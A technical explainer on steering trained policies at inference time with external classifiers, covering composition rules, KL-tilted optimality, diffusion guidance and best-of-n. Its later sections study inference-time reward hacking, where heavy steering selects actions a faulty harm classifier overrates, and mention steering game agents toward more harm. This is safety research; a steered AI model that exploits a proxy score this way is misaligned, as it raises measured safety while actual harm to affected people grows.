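# Steering a trained policy with an external classifier at inference time: when it works and when it fails

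## What it means to steer a policy with an external classifier

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a trained system follows to choose its next step. A game-playing agent's policy picks moves, a robot controller's policy picks arm movements, and a language model's policy picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers sometimes want a trained system to behave differently, for instance to avoid a certain kind of harm. One way is to leave its policy unchanged and add a second model, a classifier, that scores the policy's options. A formula then combines these scores with the policy's own probabilities. Engineers call this steering at inference time, which is when a trained model is in use and no longer learning.

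Researchers in several fields developed the technique separately. Those working on image generation call it classifier guidance, those working on text generation call it guided or controlled decoding, and roboticists call it policy steering.

### The agent and the classifier

Text games are the simplest case. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The player reads a scene and picks one action from a list. Labels record how many points each action earns and whether it involves harms such as deception, stealing or killing. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took agents trained only to collect points in these games and paired them with harm classifiers.

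The scene is the state, which is the information the agent has when it chooses. Each item on the list is an action. The agent estimates the reward that will follow from each action, and the softmax function turns these estimates into probabilities that sum to one, which make up the policy. The trained agent's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed, so it serves as the base policy to be steered. An external classifier takes the same scene and one action, and outputs a score for how likely that action is to involve, for example, deception. Mujtaba and colleagues trained one classifier for each kind of harm, using labelled scenes from games not used in the test.

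These classifiers score the action itself, but the harm often comes later. Taking a key from a hook, for example, looks harmless until the door opens. A value function accounts for this by estimating the total reward that will follow from an action, including reward from later steps. A value function can also be a classifier. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) gives a language model a reward of one if its finished answer is safe and zero if it is not. The expected reward of a half-written answer is then the probability that the finished answer will be safe, which is what a yes-or-no classifier outputs. A classifier that predicts the eventual outcome in this way is a value classifier.

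*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), an early system for steering text, shows the benefit of looking ahead. In one task, a language model had to complete rhyming couplets with ten syllables a line. One line had to rhyme with "fear", and after seven syllables the model could already have written "clear". It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable, where the rhyme belonged. Yang and Klein got this behaviour by training their classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled with how the finished text turned out. An ordinary classifier trained on whole texts has not learned to predict the outcome from an unfinished text, which is why *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) rules out off-the-shelf classifiers for this purpose.

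### Four ways to combine them

Suppose the agent is at a guarded gate and can stab the guard, offer a bribe or turn back. The base policy, trained for points, gives these actions probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The classifier's harmlessness scores, rescaled to sum to 100%, are 5%, 35% and 60%. The composition rule is the formula that combines these two sets of numbers. With these invented figures, the choice of rule changes the agent's behaviour a good deal.

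| Action | Base policy | Classifier | Average, equal weights | Product | Veto below 10% | Best of four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stab the guard | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 33% | 0% | 41% |
| Offer a bribe | 15% | 35% | 25% | 43% | 75% | 40% |
| Turn back | 5% | 60% | 32.5% | 24% | 25% | 19% |

Mujtaba and colleagues combine the agent and the classifier with a weighted average. The classifier's weight, alpha, ranges from zero, where the agent plays as before, to one, where the classifier alone decides. Alpha is one form of guidance strength, the general term for the number that sets how much the classifier counts. With equal weights, stabbing remains the most likely action in the example, because an action's average can stay high when one of the two gives it a very high probability, even if the other gives it a very low one.

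A product instead multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the classifier's score and rescales the results to sum to one, so an action needs some support from both. The bribe, which both rate as middling, comes out on top. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* that an action with zero probability under the base policy usefully stays at zero, whatever the second model's score. Under a weighted average, the classifier can bring such an action back. Yang and Klein use the product for text, multiplying the language model's probability for each next token by the classifier's probability that the finished text will have the wanted property. To give the classifier more influence, one can raise its score to a power s before multiplying, or use an exponential of the score. The result is a tilted distribution, in which the base policy's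 probabilities are shifted towards high-scoring actions.

Mujtaba and colleagues call their method policy shaping, which can mislead readers on this point. The term goes back to 2013. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues multiplied a learning agent's policy by one inferred from human "right" and "wrong" labels.

Selection works on samples instead of probabilities. The policy proposes several options, the classifier scores each, and the system acts on the best, which is called best-of-n. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) applies it to robot arms, with a temperature setting that controls how strict the choice is. At low temperature the system nearly always chooses the top-scoring action, and at higher temperatures the others keep a chance. The approach fails when none of the samples is good. In the example, all four draws are "stab the guard"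 in 41% of cases, so the system has nothing else to pick. Whatever the rule, a lot depends on coverage, the probability that the base policy already gives to good options.

A veto, the bluntest form of selection, removes every option that scores below a threshold and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Einbinder and colleagues prefer it to the exponential product because the product shifts probabilities even where the base policy would have produced a safe answer anyway. Each needless change risks harming qualities that the safety score does not measure, such as helpfulness or style. A veto with a modest threshold leaves the policy mostly unchanged.

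The table has no column for the gradient rule, because the rule makes small changes to an output, and an action chosen from a menu, such as "offer a bribe", can't be changed slightly. The rule suits outputs made of continuous numbers, such as pixels or joint angles, that a model builds up over many steps. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image appears. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on noisy images so that it could score a picture at any stage. At each step they computed the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most increase the probability of the wanted label, and shifted the step that way by an amount proportional to a scale factor s. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, do much the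 same with a robot arm, pushing a planned sequence of fifty movements towards higher predicted success while the policy is still generating it.

Gradient guidance is hard to apply to text because tokens are discrete. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes one workaround, in which gradients help to choose auxiliary tokens that then bias the model's next choice. Where gradients do apply, a strong enough push can produce an off-manifold action, which is unlike anything the policy would produce and for which neither the policy nor the classifier is reliable. Best-of-n avoids this risk because every option it considers comes from the base policy.

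The developer's access to the policy often determines which rule they can use. Averaging and multiplying need only the policy's output probabilities. Yang and Klein use only the model's output scores, and they consider just the 200 most likely tokens at each step to save computation. Best-of-n needs only samples, so Nakamoto and colleagues can treat a robot policy as a black box. A veto works with either probabilities or samples, since the developer can delete entries from a list of probabilities or resample until an output passes. The gradient rule requires the most access because the developer has to intervene in the generation process itself, and it also requires a classifier with a usable gradient. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, note that many scores in molecular design, including those from physics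 simulations, have no such gradient.

### Why steer instead of retraining or prompting

Steering directly changes how a policy's outputs are selected, without changing its weights. Retraining changes the weights, and prompting affects the output only by changing the input text.

Steering is appealing partly because these alternatives have drawbacks. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, write that retraining can overwrite what a model already knows, takes a lot of data and computation, and is impossible for outsiders when a company doesn't release the weights. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, add that developers may have to retrain for each new application, group of users or safety requirement. Prompting needs little data or computation, but *PromptCD* (2026)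 describes its effects as "often inconsistent".

Hossain and colleagues also describe an organisation that has approved a policy and would have to validate it again after any change. This is a weaker argument for steering than it looks, because the organisation presumably approved the policy's behaviour, which steering is meant to change. A steered system that stays close to the approved one may need less checking, but it still needs some.

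An operator can also adjust the steering strength, alpha or s, between runs or set it differently for different users, without changing either model. Mujtaba and colleagues also used steering in the opposite direction, to make agents trained to avoid harm commit more of it.

One classifier can serve many policies. Nakamoto and colleagues used a single value function with five robot policies that had different designs and training data. *ABI* (2026) likewise reuses one frozen critic (another name for a value function) on policies that had learned from critics of their own. Reuse is a little more limited in text, since Yang and Klein's classifier works only with language models that divide text into the same tokens as it does.

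Someone still has to train the classifier, and Yang and Klein sampled ten million pieces of text to train theirs for couplets. Scoring many options at every step takes time too. Steering also assumes that the base policy can already generate workable actions and has trouble only in choosing among them, a premise *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states explicitly for robots. If a policy never produces a good action, a better selector won't fix it.

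### What counts as success

Steering holds when the true score improves and the system stays good at its original job. The true score is the verdict of an independent and reliable judge on harm, or on whatever else the classifier is meant to control. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an agent that turns back at every gate does no harm, and switching the classifier off preserves the agent's original performance.

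For the second claim a simple ratio will do:

$$\text{retained competence} = \frac{\text{steered score} - \text{random score}}{\text{base score} - \text{random score}}$$

All three scores measure performance at the original task, such as game points, and the random score belongs to an agent that picks actions at random. A result of one means that steering did not reduce performance, and zero means that the steered agent plays no better than chance. If a random agent earns 10 points, the base policy 30 and the steered agent 14, retained competence is (14 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 20%. Dividing 14 by 30 would give nearly half, which is too high because it includes the 10 points that random actions earn.

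The formula adapts one commonly used to compare agents on Atari games, which also subtracts the random score but divides by a human player's lead over random, as in *ANO* (2026). Simulated robotics uses an expert policy instead of a human, and *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports results on that scale, with random play at 0 and the expert at 100. With the base policy in the denominator, the ratio measures how much of that policy's skill remains after steering. It becomes meaningless when the base policy barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. The ratio can also exceed one. Robot steering usually aims to raise task success itself, so the two claims become the same and a ratio at or below one is a failure.

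The classifier's own score is the obvious measure for the first claim, but it is the wrong one, because it is only a proxy for the true score and steering raises it by construction. Even if the classifier output random numbers, picking the highest-scoring of sixteen options at every step would raise the average score substantially while leaving the agent's behavior unchanged.

A good classifier has a subtler version of the same problem. If two actions are equally harmful and the classifier underrates the harm in one of them, steering favours that one, so the classifier's mistakes appear in the agent's behaviour more often than its test results would suggest. Mujtaba and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.8% for their harm classifiers, but that figure is for labelled examples from the games, not for the actions a steered agent chooses. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey,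 lists potential "reward hacking" among the drawbacks of steering with an external reward model. Over-optimisation begins when extra pressure on the proxy score starts to lower the true score.

So the evaluation has to be independent of the classifier. The text-game evaluation uses expert labels on each action, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues check whether the stapler ended up in the box. Even a separate evaluation can be too narrow. Yang and Klein used a rule-based checker for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, the same three properties their classifiers had learned to predict. The steered model's couplets scored about as well as Shakespeare's, a result Yang and Klein warn against taking seriously.

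A steered agent's score also needs to be compared with those of other agents. The unsteered base policy is the natural starting point, since it shows what steering changed. A random agent is useful because steering could reduce harm without choosing actions well. In the experiments of Mujtaba and colleagues, the points-trained agent committed about 1.6 times as many violations as random play, so steering could cut harm substantially just by making the agent play at random. The third comparison is with an oracle, an agent that avoids harm using the true labels instead of a classifier's predictions. The gap between the steered agent and the oracle suggests how much harm a better classifier could still prevent. The oracle commits violations too, probably because the games often offer a less serious violation, such as lying instead of killing, but no harmless option. It is a benchmark only for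 avoiding harm, since it does not take points into account.

Robot experiments need a further control, because merely disturbing a policy or sampling from it more often can change the result. Yang, Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the classifier's pushes with equally large pushes in random directions, and *ABI* compares its critic's choice with a random pick from sixteen proposals.

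## What theory guarantees when the classifier is right

Much of the theory of steering assumes that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that, for example, nine in ten of the actions it scores at 90% are acceptable. A steered policy can still behave badly under this assumption, but one can work out exactly how it will behave.

### The best trade between score and change

A developer who steers a policy wants higher scores, but also wants to change the policy as little as possible, since it is already good at its job. KL divergence measures the change. If the base policy gives action a the probability $\pi_0(a)$ and the steered policy gives it $\pi(a)$, the divergence is

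$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the steered policy favours actions that the base policy seldom takes. Writing $r(a)$ for an action's score, the developer's problem is to choose the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where β is the price of each unit of change. To solve it, define a new distribution,

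$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

in which Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this definition to give $r(a)$, and putting the result into J, leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when the steered policy equals the tilted distribution $\pi^*$. For any other policy, J is below this maximum by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

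The product rule is the special case in which the score is $\log c(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the classifier's probability that an action is acceptable. With $s = 1/\beta$, the tilted distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,c(a)^s$, so a high guidance strength $s$ corresponds to a small penalty $\beta$ on changing the policy. If the developer uses $c(a)$ itself as the score, the multiplier is $e^{s\,c(a)}$, which is more lenient because an action that is certain to break the constraint keeps some probability instead of losing all of it, as it would under the product rule.

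The same proof works for long sequences of actions, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for the full series of states an agent passes through. Retraining a language model with a KL penalty also targets the tilted distribution, so in principle steering can reach the same result without changing the weights.

Theory guarantees that no policy with the same or a smaller KL divergence from the base policy has a higher average score than the steered policy. It doesn't guarantee that the steered policy does its job well. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) include the KL penalty in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* because they expect a language model that drifts too far from the base model to get worse in other ways. That is reasonable, but KL divergence only compares probabilities, and two policies equally far from the base policy can differ greatly in how well they do the job.

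Best-of-n comes close to the same optimum, according to results that Mudgal and colleagues cite. The divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for sixteen draws.

### Strength one is Bayes' rule

At s = 1, the product rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new information:

$$P(a\mid\text{acceptable})=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,c(a)}{\sum_{b}\pi_0(b)\,c(b)}$$

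The steered policy chooses each action with the probability that the base policy would have chosen it, given that the choice turns out to be acceptable. One could get the same distribution by running the base policy many times in a simulator and discarding every unacceptable attempt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the general case the same way, treating the base policy as the prior and the score as the evidence.

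Steering at s = 1 multiplies the base policy's odds between two actions by the ratio of their probabilities of being acceptable. If both are equally likely to be acceptable, the policy's preference for the more effective one doesn't change, which is a good reason to expect it to stay competent. Higher strengths raise that ratio to the power s, so small differences in acceptability start to outweigh large differences in usefulness.

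### What happens as the strength rises

Suppose an agent has three actions. A works but is nearly always harmful, B works and is usually harmless, and C is useless but almost always harmless. The base policy gives them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The classifier estimates their chances of being harmless at 2%, 90% and 98%, and these estimates are correct.

At s = 1, the three products are 0.014, 0.225 and 0.049. Dividing each by their sum, 0.288, gives probabilities of 5%, 78% and 17%. The table compares the product rule with other rules. "Works" is the combined probability of A and B, and "violations" is how often the chosen action is unacceptable.

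| Rule | A | B | C | Works | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70% | 25% | 5% | 95% | 71% |
| Average, equal weights | 36% | 36% | 28% | 72% | 39% |
| Product, s = 1 | 5% | 78% | 17% | 83% | 13% |
| Product, s = 10 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 68% | 7% |
| Product, s = 50 | 0% | 7% | 93% | 7% | 3% |
| Veto below 50% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 83% | 9% |

Under the average, even a score of zero would leave A at 35%.

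The product at s = 1 cuts violations from 71% to 13%, and the chosen action still works 83% of the time. Random choice would work two-thirds of the time, so retained competence is about 58%. Most of the remaining violations come from B, which is unacceptable 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the base policy's actions in cases where the outcome was acceptable, but sampling from that distribution doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome.

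Raising s to 50 removes another ten percentage points of violations but makes the agent nearly useless, much worse than random play. The scores of B and C differ only by a ratio of 1.09, but raising that ratio to the 50th power gives about 71, which outweighs the base policy's five-to-one preference for B. B's probability peaks at about 81% when s is a little below 2, and C, the useless action, becomes the most likely when s exceeds about 19.

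This happens even when every classifier score is accurate (an error in a score would grow in the same way). The classifier measures only harm, and the base policy is the system's only source of information about what works. As the strength s rises, that information has less influence, so too much strength makes the system harmless but useless.

The veto beats the product at s = 1 on both measures here. This is consistent with the optimality proof because the veto moves further from the base policy, with a KL divergence of 1.20 against 0.97. The veto also depends on a well-placed threshold. At 95% instead of 50%, it would remove B as well and leave only C.

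### When the harm comes later

A language model or a game agent makes many choices in a row, and the constraint usually applies to the whole sequence. Discarding unacceptable sequences still gives the right distribution, but it can take an enormous number of draws. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when steering at most doubles the probability of any single token, it can multiply the probability of a complete answer by two for every token in it. A hundred-token answer could therefore take around 2¹⁰⁰ draws.

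Steering one step at a time avoids this cost. The exact rule for the next action is

$$\pi^*(a\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid\text{history})\;V(\text{history},a)$$

V is the average multiplier that finished sequences would receive if the base policy continued after action a. With a yes-or-no constraint, the multiplier is one or zero, so V is the output of a value classifier and the formula is Bayes' rule again. According to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026), sampling from the tilted distribution is typically intractable without guidance from V. With exact values for every partial sequence, sampling time grows only linearly with sequence length.

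A classifier that scores single actions can't do this job, however accurate it is. In a text game, for example, a player might have the choice to take a key from a hook or walk on, and neither action is itself a violation. But taking the key leads to a violation nine times in ten, because it opens a door with a guard behind it and the player must then lie to the guard or attack. Walking on leads to a violation one time in twenty.

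| First action | Base policy | Score of the action alone | Chance of no violation | Steered by action score | Steered by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 80% | 100% | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Walk on | 20% | 100% | 95% | 20% | 70% |

The single-action classifier correctly gives both first actions a perfect score of one, so the product rule leaves the policy unchanged at that step, and 73% of games still contain a violation. A higher strength doesn't change this, because one raised to any power is one. The classifier correctly gives low scores to lying and attacking, but only once the guard has appeared and the agent has no other options. The rule then rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so the agent still commits one of the two violations.

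A value classifier scores taking the key at 10% and walking on at 95%. At s = 1, the agent takes the key 30% of the time, and violations fall to 30%. At s = 2, violations fall to 9%. Some violations always remain in this game because the agent doesn't decide whether a guard is there. A text generator has more control because it writes every later token itself. With exact values and a yes-or-no constraint, it would never complete an unacceptable text.

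Mudgal and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. Their prefix scorer is a separate network that reads a partly written response. It estimates V*, the reward that the finished response would earn on average if the base model wrote the rest without steering. They then pose the trade-off between score and change separately for each token, with V* as the score. The derivation is the one above, and it gives

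$$\pi^*(z\mid\text{prefix})\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid\text{prefix})\;e^{s\,V^*(\text{prefix},\,z)}$$

for each possible next token z.

Nobody can calculate V* by listing every continuation, so Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to learn it. The first, from Yang and Klein, labels each unfinished text with the outcome of the finished one. Any single label is noisy, since the same opening can end well or badly, but the labels average out to V* if the base model wrote the training texts. The second uses the Bellman identity, under which the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the value of a finished response equals its reward. Training moves the scorer's estimate for each prefix towards the weighted average of its estimates one token later. This method can learn from texts that the base model didn't write, but it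 still needs that model's token probabilities.

The per-token objective, which Mudgal and colleagues call "more restrictive", differs slightly from the objective for the whole response. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their expected rewards are equal, so the per-token rule treats them alike. The rule that is exact for whole responses instead averages the exponential of s times the final reward. At s = 5 that gives 12.2 for the safe token and 74.7 for the risky one, so it prefers the risky token by about six to one. This preference is correct because later steering can favour the good ending, whereas the per-token rule values each token as if no more steering would follow.

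Either way, the guarantee requires the true values, which Rohatgi and colleagues point out are usually intractable to compute. The same problem arises in robotics. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derive the exact rule for a robot that must avoid obstacles. This rule multiplies the base policy's probability for each movement by the average of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all the ways the motion might continue. They approximate that average either by simulating a batch of possible futures while the robot moves or by training a critic in advance.

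### Why image guidance is exact only at strength one

A diffusion model learns from images with added random noise, ranging from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image completely. For each noise level, it learns the direction of change that most quickly makes a noisy image more probable, which is the gradient of the log probability density. Each denoising step moves the image roughly in that direction.

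Researchers call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to a classifier's score. Let $p_t(x)$ be the density of noisy images at noise level t, and let $c_t(x)$ be the classifier's probability that the noisy image x began as a picture with the wanted label. The product rule gives a density proportional to $p_t(x)\,c_t(x)^s$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the normalising constant, which doesn't depend on x:

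$$\nabla\log p_t^{\text{guided}}(x)=\nabla\log p_t(x)+s\,\nabla\log c_t(x)$$

This is Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance rule. The constant drops out, which avoids having to sum over every possible image to compute it. In the version of their sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, the base model outputs a bell-shaped distribution for the next image. The logarithm of the classifier's output is almost linear over such a small step, so multiplying the distribution by that output just shifts its centre. This approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

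At s = 1, the rule is Bayes' rule at every noise level, so the guided gradient is exactly the one a model trained only on images of the wanted class would have learned. The sampler therefore produces the correct distribution for that class.

Dhariwal and Nichol argued that strengths s other than one are also sound, because they correspond to a classifier whose probabilities have been raised to the power s and rescaled. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, showed that no single constant can rescale the probabilities correctly for every image. With two labels and s = 2, the squared probabilities sum to 0.5 for an image rated 50–50 and to 0.82 for one rated 90–10. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite this result as proof that strengths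 other than one don't generally correspond to a valid probability density. This slightly overstates the result, which concerns probabilities over labels. For one chosen label, the guided density over images is valid at each noise level taken alone.

The main problem is that the guided densities at different noise levels are not noised versions of a single distribution. To sample from a tilted distribution, the model needs the gradients for images that are tilted first and then noised, but the guidance rule adds the noise first and tilts afterwards. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, point out that the order matters at every guidance strength except 0 (no guidance) and 1.

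*Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the correct guidance term. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one. The exact method raises the classifier's probability for each clean image to the power s, the guidance strength, and then averages, whereas ordinary guidance averages first and raises the result to the power s. The correct term is a value function for diffusion because it scores a noisy image by the finished images it could become. When the label of every clean image is certain, each probability is one or zero, so raising it to the power s doesn't change it. The correct push is then the same at every strength, but ordinary guidance multiplies it by s.

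Chidambaram and colleagues work out the consequences for two classes of image that don't overlap. Every image in the wanted class gets a perfect score, so the tilted distribution is the same at any strength s. But as s rises, the guided samples crowd towards the edge of the wanted class that is furthest from the other class, and they lose their variety. The proof assumes that the models have no errors.

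Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, quantify the mismatch. They study a common variant that replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between two diffusion models, one given the label and one not. In their simplest case, an "image" is a single number, and the tilted distribution at strength 5 has a variance of 0.33. By their formulas, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces a variance of 0.22, and one that adds none produces 0.06. At strength 1, all three variances are equal. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses exact calculations and finds a similar mismatch at every strength above 1 in diffusion models that generate discrete tokens.

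The form of the distortion depends on the models. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, assume that the model without the label is much cruder than the one with it, an assumption they consider more realistic. Guidance then exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of image and also draws samples towards the one image the sampler would produce from zero starting noise. They prove that this second effect has a limit. Since the cruder model is only an approximation, their result applies less directly to a classifier that is right.

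Exact guidance is possible in principle. Lu and colleagues train a network to estimate the correct term by comparing groups of noisy images, and prove that this would succeed with unlimited data and capacity. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, avoid the extra term for data made of binary values. They feed the base model a shifted and rescaled input, which gives exactly the right answer for some tilts. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for such inputs, so they had to change the training, and developers can't simply apply the method to a finished model. The gradient rule also needs the classifier's gradients to be correct, not just its scores, and Kawar and colleagues note that a classifier can be highly accurate while its gradients are arbitrarily wrong.

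## What theory predicts when the classifier is wrong

Aשingle classifier error on a rare action can ruin a steered policy. The earlier example had actions A (effective but harmful), B (effective and usually harmless) and C (harmless but useless). We now add action D, which always breaks the constraint. The base policy picks D about one time in a thousand, but the classifier wrongly gives it a 99.9% chance of being harmless, the highest score of the four. The table shows what the product rule does as the guidance strength s rises.

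| Strength s | A | B | C | D | Violations, by the classifier's estimate | True violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.1% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 5% | 78% | 17% | 0.3% | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 0.8% | 7% | 8% |
| 50 | 0% | 6% | 89% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 48% | 1% | 49% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

True violations are lowest, at about 6.5%, when s is near 35. Beyond that point they rise while the classifier's estimate keeps falling, which is over-optimisation. D's score is only 1.02 times C's, but at s = 500 that ratio grows to about 15,000, which outweighs the base policy's fifty-to-one preference for C.

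An accuracy test on actions sampled from the base policy would probably miss the problem, because D appears only about once in a thousand samples. The classifier can therefore be very accurate on the policy's usual behaviour and still fail badly when steering selects for high scores.

Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and the highest estimate is usually too high, so the winner overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) applies the idea to steering. An option can score highly because it is good or because the classifier overrates it, so choosing the top score favours overrated options as well as good ones.

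The curse alone makes scores too optimistic, but it doesn't necessarily make outcomes worse. Suppose true quality and the classifier's errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. An option's true quality is, on average, half as far above the mean as its score, so picking higher-scoring options still helps, but only half as much as it appears to. The true quality of the chosen option falls only if the highest-scoring options are worse than those just below them, as D is worse than C.

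### Does more pressure always backfire?

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any steering method with one adjustable strength, such as the n in best-of-n. Raising the strength must increase both the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the base policy. Hacking occurs if, beyond some threshold, the average true score drops below its value at the threshold while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. The threshold is therefore the best setting.

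To analyse this, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base policy's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. This doesn't change which output best-of-n chooses, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. They assume that no two outputs tie and that true scores are bounded. They also assume that raising the strength always shifts probability towards higher percentiles in a regular way, a condition that best-of-n satisfies.

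By their first theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the average true score then either moves in one direction as the strength rises or reverses exactly once. That allows four patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall (hacking), and a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking. By a corollary, the pattern depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the percentile at the two ends of the range.

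Even taken at face value, this result does not make hacking "inevitable", because one of the four patterns is steady improvement. Hacking follows only if quality rises at the bottom of the range and falls at the top.

The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose an output at percentile u has a true score of $u-u^{10}+u^{100}$, which stays between 0 and 1 and meets all the conditions. Under best-of-n, the average true score is

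$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+10}+\frac{n}{n+100}$$

This rises from 0.42 at one draw to 0.55 at four, falls to 0.45 at 26, and then climbs towards 1. It changes direction twice, whereas the corollary wrongly predicts steady improvement. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the steering strength. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. That is plausible for many classifiers, but a developer would have to check it. In this example, a developer who stopped at the first decline would settle for 0.55, although a thousand draws would give 0.92.

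Khalaf and colleagues' toy example meets the stricter condition. True quality at score percentile $u$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so it peaks at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. On a scale where the best possible output scores 1, best-of-n averages 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with twelve or thirteen, and 0.32 with eighty.

### Hedging against a wrong score

If too much pressure is harmful, the remedy is to apply less. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging and compare three ways to control the pressure.

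Ordinary best-of-n has a single control, the number of draws n, which has to be a whole number.

Soft best-of-n adds a temperature setting like the one described earlier for robot arms. It picks one of the n outputs at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where r is the output's score. At λ = 0 the result is the unsteered base policy, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At intermediate values, an output that the classifier overrates isn't always chosen. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this smoothing helps most when the classifier is poor. The drawback is that the user has to set both n and λ.

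Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which has only one parameter, μ. It takes a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many draws. The result is very close to a tilted distribution because the chance that all the extra draws fall below percentile u is $e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, which is exponential in u, much like the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal rule. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 above the minimum for the same average percentile. Best-of-Poisson thus samples from a nearly optimal distribution with little compute, but that distribution is optimal for the proxy score, so if the classifier overrates D, Best-of-Poisson also selects D too often.

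Protection comes from choosing the right strength, and the researchers' HedgeTune algorithm does this as follows:

1. Collect a set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. For a given strength, use these pairs to estimate whether a slightly higher strength would raise or lower the average true score.
4. Search for the strength at which the effect is zero, and for best-of-n round it to a whole number.

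For best-of-n, step 4 means solving

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true score at percentile u. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that, within a batch of draws, choosing a higher percentile no longer goes with a higher true score on average.

The search runs on recorded scores, without the language model. But if the curve turns more than once, a zero could be a low point or a minor peak, so plotting the whole curve is safer. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of a single turn doesn't cover soft best-of-n, where they also ran into numerical instability.

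Their first experiment used a deliberately faulty classifier. A small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which text people prefer) supplied the "true" scores. The classifier's scores were identical except at the top, where the researchers reversed the order so that better summaries scored lower. They varied this faulty region from the top 20% to the top 5%. Success meant beating a randomly chosen summary by at least 10% on the true score.

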